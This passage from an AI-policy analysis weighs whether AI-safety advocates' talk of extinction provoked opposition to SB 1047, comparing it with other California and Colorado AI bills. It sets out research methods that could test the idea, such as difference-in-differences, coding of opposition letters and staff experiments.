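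People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands didn't have this effect when the group making them used ordinary tactics.

This distinction matters for AI because most of the proposals Weiss-Blatt lists are radical demands made by ordinary means, such as open letters and published plans. If the result also holds for AI, such proposals should have neither raised nor lowered public support for SB 1047. Disruptive protests might help moderate groups, though earlier experiments found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them.

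But the result may not carry over well to AI. In the experiments, the two groups were clearly separate and nobody was trying to blur the difference. In the AI dispute, opponents tell voters and officials that moderate experts and extreme campaigners share the same donors and beliefs, which is sometimes true. Most people also knew about animal rights and climate change before the experiments, whereas in 2023 few had heard of any AI safety group, so few could compare one with another. And the attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026 was far more violent than blocking traffic, so these experiments are weak evidence of its effects.

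The research on gay rights is closer in one respect, since Bishin, Hayes and colleagues looked for backlash to policy victories rather than to activists. They found none after invented news stories or after real Supreme Court rulings. The nearest AI equivalents are SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and national surveys since they passed don't show a turn against regulation either. However, far fewer people noticed those laws than noticed the marriage rulings, and people who don't know about a law can't react against it. Opinions about AI law are also less settled, so a frightening accident or a well-funded campaign could shift them more, in either direction.

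### A backlash that polls would miss

Public support can hold steady even while politicians, companies or researchers react strongly. In the seven-country experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else, although they preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms. If legislators usually meet people from this group, they may hear more doubts about safety rules than a poll would show.

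Expertise alone doesn't explain the opposition to SB 1047. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. Yet the experts worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much. The people who fought the bill were a narrower group than AI experts in general.

The bill's opponents also cared much more than its supporters in the general public. A founder who expects a law to ruin the company will call a legislator, hire a lobbyist or sign a letter, while most of the 62% who told Colson and Ball that they supported the bill probably did nothing else about it. Newsom vetoed it two weeks after that poll. In July, 52% of Californians had wanted him to sign it and 14% had wanted a veto. The remaining third weren't sure, and were unlikely to hold either decision against him.

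## How to test whether safety advocacy caused the opposition

Polls of voters can't explain why a trade association or a governor turned against a bill. To find out, researchers have to study organisations and officials, and they have to be clear about what they are estimating:

*Backlash = observed opposition − opposition expected without the campaign*

"Without the campaign" could mean more than one thing. If it means that safety advocates had done nothing, perhaps nobody would have introduced SB 1047, and every letter against it would count as backlash. The same is true of any bill, so we would learn nothing about the effect of alarm. A more useful comparison keeps the bill's duties the same and changes only the argument for it, for example from preventing extinction to preventing cyberattacks.

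This version measures the direct effect of alarm. It leaves out any indirect effect through the bill itself, since frightened sponsors may write stricter bills. To include that, a researcher would have to compare SB 1047 with the bill calmer sponsors would have written, and nobody knows what that bill would have contained.

### Causes that moved at the same time

At least four other things could have raised opposition while the advocates were campaigning.

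| Rival cause | How it could raise opposition to a safety bill | Comparison that would help to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI investment boom | More companies and investors have something to lose | Another AI bill in the same year |
| The 2024 election | Politicians reconsider which donors and voters they need | Another bill in the same state and session |
| Competition with China | Any limit on American developers looks riskier | Another bill that binds the same developers |
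| The cost of the rules | Companies fight whatever is expensive | A bill with similar costs, or the same bill with a different justification |

Cost is the hardest to remove, because alarm and strict rules usually arrive together.

### Lobbying before and after the warnings

In an interrupted time series, researchers measure something repeatedly, extend the earlier trend past an event, and treat the gap between the trend and what happened as the event's effect. Here they could count the clients whose quarterly federal lobbying reports mention AI. A jump just after the open letters of 2023, with no similar jump in lobbying on other technologies, would support the backlash theory. A rise that began earlier, or only after legislators published a costly bill, would count against it.

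The main weakness is that OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the first open letter, in the same quarter, so quarterly reports can't separate their effects. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, which either event could explain.

Colorado's records are much better suited to this design, because they show each client's position on a bill and when that position took effect. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the filings on SB 24-205, the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed the bill from 12 April, sought amendments from 4 May and only monitored it from 6 May. Two other unions, representing teachers and truck drivers, dropped their opposition by 8 May. A House committee had amended the bill on 4 May, so the unions were probably reacting to the bill's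 text. Researchers could track positions on a safety bill in the same way and check whether organisations changed position after an amendment or after an alarming speech.

### Subtracting a comparison bill

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in one group with the change in another that did not experience the supposed cause:

*Effect = (S₂ − S₁) − (C₂ − C₁)*

*S* is the number of groups opposed to a safety bill, and *C* is the number opposed to a comparison bill. The subscript 1 means before the safety bill's sponsors start warning about extinction, and 2 means after. The first bracket is the total change in opposition to the safety bill, and the second estimates how much it would have changed without the warnings.

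All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Groups opposed before | Groups opposed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bill | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Comparison bill | 8 | 35 | +27 |
| Estimated effect of the warnings | | | +3 |

The safety bill gained 30 opponents, while the comparison bill gained 27 without any talk of extinction. By this method, the warnings account for only three of the safety bill's new opponents, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that opposition to the bill had quadrupled.

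The estimate depends on which bill researchers use for comparison. If opposition to the other bill had risen only from 8 to 20, the estimated effect would be 18. The estimate also depends on whether researchers compare the number of groups added or the rate of growth. In the table, opposition to the comparison bill grew to almost 4.4 times its earlier level. At that rate, the safety bill would have had about 44 opponents, four more than it did, so the warnings would seem to have slightly reduced opposition. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

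The method assumes that, without the warnings, both bills would have gained opponents at the same pace. Researchers can test this only indirectly, by checking whether the pace was the same before the warnings. The method also assumes that the warnings affected only the safety bill. If talk of extinction made companies suspicious of every AI rule, opposition to the comparison bill would rise too, and subtracting that rise would understate the backlash. This is a serious possibility, since the leaked draft of Trump's executive order blamed a "fear-based" strategy even for Colorado's discrimination law. A second comparison from outside AI, such as a privacy bill, would help detect this effect.

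Research on wind farms provides an example of a stronger comparison. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), the political scientist Leah Stokes compared voting in places with and without turbine projects over several elections in Ontario, where the provincial government had promoted wind power over local objections. Companies prefer to build where the wind is strong, so Stokes used wind strength to separate the effect of the turbines from that of local politics. The governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote near turbines, and the effect extended about three kilometres.

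AI policy has no source of natural variation like the wind, because sponsors decide which bills to defend with talk of extinction, and they probably choose the ones with the strictest duties. The study also shows that a generally popular policy can provoke strong opposition among the people it burdens, whatever its supporters say about it.

### Bills that did not rely on extinction

If AI bills with other justifications met similar resistance, alarm about AI isn't needed to explain what happened to SB 1047. The table includes three such bills and a smaller safety bill from Colorado.

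| Bill | Main concern | Opponents on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Catastrophe | 21 in June, more than 150 in August | Vetoed |
| AB 2930, California, 2024 | Discrimination | 26 in July | Narrowed, then withdrawn |
| SB 24-205, Colorado, 2024 | Discrimination | 14 at some point, and nearly 50 others seeking amendments | Signed, delayed, then replaced |
| AB 1064, California, 2025 | Harm to children | 6 in September | Vetoed |
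| HB25-1212, Colorado, 2025 | Public safety | 10 | Lapsed without a final vote |

Colorado's SB 24-205 required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for decisions such as hiring didn't discriminate unlawfully. The House passed it 41–22 and the Senate 28–7, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations.

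Most of the resistance came afterwards. In February 2025 a state task force warned that the law could overwhelm smaller employers, and some 200 business leaders wrote to Polis about it, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado AI Law Update*. Even Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have enforced the law, told legislators that the required impact assessments could be costly and that start-ups should be exempt (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025).

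That August, Polis called a special session, partly to reconsider the law. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence a single bill over six days, according to an Axios Denver count cited in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. They weren't all on the same side. Legislators postponed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, Government Technology (2025) reported.

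The law never took effect. After xAI sued in April 2026 and the Justice Department moved to join the case, the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until the state had written detailed rules or legislators had amended it (Alston & Bird, 2026). In May, Polis signed a replacement that removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for risk management programmes (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

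This defeat was at least as complete as the veto of SB 1047, and the recorded complaints were about cost and vague terms. The comparison is less clean for the final stage, because by then the federal government was attacking state AI laws in general. But the delay came three months before Trump singled out Colorado in an executive order.

**AB 2930**, the California discrimination bill most similar to the Colorado law, went through the legislature in the same session as SB 1047, so the two bills faced the same election and the same investment boom. IAPP's *A View from DC* traces both AB 2930 and the Colorado law to AB 331, a California bill that failed in 2023.

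In July 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 26 opponents of AB 2930, mostly banks, insurers and health care organisations. Only two of them had been among the 21 opponents of SB 1047 in June, which suggests that who opposes a bill depends mainly on whose business it affects. The Assembly had passed AB 2930 by 50–14, close to its later 48–16 vote on SB 1047. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against AB 2930, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew the bill after a Senate committee limited it to employment.

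The next year, Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, a bill to stop companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, hold sexual conversations or do certain other kinds of harm. The Assembly passed it 59–12. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed six opponents in September, five of which had also registered opposition to SB 1047 in June 2024. These business and technology associations would evidently oppose an AI bill even without hearing arguments about extinction.

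Their arguments were also familiar. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, objected in a floor alert to vague definitions and unclear compliance burdens, and said the bill would probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. Opponents later argued that companies could comply only by banning everyone under 18 from general-purpose AI.

Newsom adopted this argument in his veto message (California Legislature, 2025). He wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such tools, though he strongly supported its goal and promised to work on another bill. He had similarly endorsed the aim of SB 1047 but rejected its method. By July 2026 the state Senate had passed a follow-up bill on children's chatbots 39–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026).

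### How similar are the cases?

The similar outcomes show that strict AI bills can fail without any talk of extinction. Such talk may still have affected SB 1047, since bills can fail for different reasons.

The opposition to SB 1047 was also unusually broad. Pluribus News reported that the bill's opponents outnumbered its supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis. The ratio was about two to one for AB 2930, while AB 1064 had 23 supporters and six opponents. KQED reported in 2024 that technology lobbies had mostly kept their complaints about California's AI bills inside Sacramento, with SB 1047 the notable exception. Yet SB 1047 would have directly bound only a few large developers, while the discrimination bills covered employers, banks and hospitals.

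Alarm could explain the difference, but so could the letter Y Combinator organised and the threat to open models. None of the three comparison bills threatened open models in the same way.

AB 1064 is also limited as a comparison because its supporters made frightening claims too, describing children who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The case can show that a bill meets resistance without claims about extinction, but not how a bill would fare without frightening claims of any kind.

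Colorado's 2025 safety bill, HB25-1212, allows a comparison with the state's discrimination law under the same disclosure rules. The bill's supporters included the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group, and Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025) lists ten opponents, all businesses or business groups. Of the 14 clients that had opposed the discrimination law, ten were also businesses or business groups.

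The totals are equal, but groups shifted in both directions. Eight of the safety bill's ten opponents, including TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, had only sought amendments to the discrimination law. This hardening could be evidence of a backlash. But Google and Amazon, which had also sought amendments in 2024, only monitored the safety bill, and the three unions that had softened on the discrimination law supported the safety bill. The business groups may also have hardened because they regretted letting the discrimination law pass, not because of the safety campaign.

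Counting opponents can also mislead because the total may combine those who want less regulation with those who want more. The American Civil Liberties Union's California branch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, both opposed AB 2930, and groups like these may think a bill is too weak. Researchers should count the two kinds of opponents separately.

### What opponents write

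Researchers can also sort the objections in letters, testimony and press releases into categories, such as cost, liability, open models, vagueness, and disbelief in the danger or hostility to the people who warn about it. Two people would classify every objection separately and compare results. If many opponents of a safety bill complained only about the warnings, especially people who had never lobbied before, that would support the backlash theory. Finding mostly the same objections that opponents of AB 1064 raised would count against the theory.

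The *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 is a good place to try this, because many of its 228 signatories added comments. In a rough count of the first 45, six dismissed the danger or the people who warned about it. One asked Newsom to ignore "these doomsayers" and another complained of "fear mongering". Four of the six also objected to the bill's effects on business, innovation or open-source software, which leaves two who objected only to the idea that AI was dangerous. Most of the others wrote about innovation, open models or companies leaving California.

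This method's main weakness is that people don't always give their real reasons. Counting signatures can also greatly overstate how much independent evidence a letter contains. At least four people appear on the list twice, and seven signatories worked for Black Forest Labs. Another five came from the Abundance Institute, which had published the primer on AI "technopanic" that spring.

The same person may also appear in several sources. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress complained about "theoretical harms" in the letter. In the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, he accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies". A careless researcher would count these as two separate reactions to the warnings.

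### The same bill with different reasons

An experiment can separate the effect of alarming language from the effect of a bill's cost, which isn't possible by studying the real bills. The design already suggested for voters, which varies only the reason given for a bill, would also work with legislators' staff. Researchers could add a fourth version that cites fraud, and ask each staffer whether they would recommend voting for the bill. If staffers who read about extinction supported the bill less than the others did, that would be good evidence that alarming language causes opposition, while equal or higher support would count against it.

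Recruiting enough people would be difficult. Researchers would need nearly 400 people for each version, or more than 1,500 for four versions, to reliably detect a fall in support from 50% to 40%. Congress has 535 voting members, so almost three people from every office would have to take part. About 100 people per version would be enough to detect a fall of 20 points, but researchers could easily miss a smaller effect.

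Staff might also recognise the bill and respond to its reputation, and a page of text can't reproduce a year of campaigning or the pressure of a donor's call. Legislators were not the main obstacle to SB 1047, so the experiment would be more informative if run on start-up founders, companies' policy staff and governors' advisers, though they are even harder to recruit.

Advocacy groups could run a more realistic version themselves. A group like ControlAI, which already seeks parliamentarians' support, could randomly choose whether to open each new meeting by discussing extinction or cyberattacks, then record who later supports or opposes its proposals. It would have to publish the results even if they were embarrassing.

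### Documents and interviews

In process tracing, researchers reconstruct a decision step by step and check for the evidence that each explanation predicts. Suppose they ask why an investment firm fought SB 1047. If alarm provoked the firm, its partners must have known about the warnings before they decided to oppose the bill. A memo showing they made that decision before hearing the warnings, because of estimated compliance costs, would be strong evidence against backlash in that firm. An email in which a partner wrote that the firm could accept the rules but not the people behind them would be strong evidence of backlash. The absence of such an email would mean little, because people rarely write such things down.

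Few of these documents are public. Companies keep their emails private, and California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence. Interviews are easier to arrange, but a lobbyist may prefer to attribute the opposition to the advocates' extremism rather than to a client's interest in protecting its profits, and an advocate has the opposite incentive.

People who changed position, such as the California Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, would be the most useful to interview. The eight Colorado business groups that moved from seeking amendments to outright opposition could explain whether the safety campaign, the 2024 law or the new bill's text caused the change. Interviewers should ask about the discrimination bill before anyone mentions extinction, to avoid suggesting the answer.

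### What researchers could do now

Researchers can already use public records to code the letters and to run a much better difference-in-differences study than a single pair of bills allows. California's committee analyses list supporters and opponents at successive hearings, and Colorado's filings add dates. Researchers could collect these records for every AI bill since 2023 and note each bill's likely cost, the industries it affects, and whether its sponsors spoke of extinction. They could then compare bills of similar cost without cherry-picking.

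Even this larger study would depend heavily on a few cases, because sponsors have rarely used extinction to justify a state bill. SB 53 would be especially valuable because it had the same author as SB 1047 and many of the same supporters, but its duties were much cheaper to meet. If the sponsors' reputation caused the opposition to SB 1047, much of that opposition should have returned in 2025. If cost caused it, most of the start-ups and professors who opposed SB 1047 should not have opposed SB 53. But SB 53's supporters also had an expert report to cite by then, so a fall in opposition wouldn't prove that cost was the only cause.

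The federal time series is also feasible but would be the least informative, because so many events happened in the same quarter. The experiments depend more on money and willing participants than on records. Process tracing can begin with interviews, but the most revealing documents may stay private unless a lawsuit or leak makes them public.
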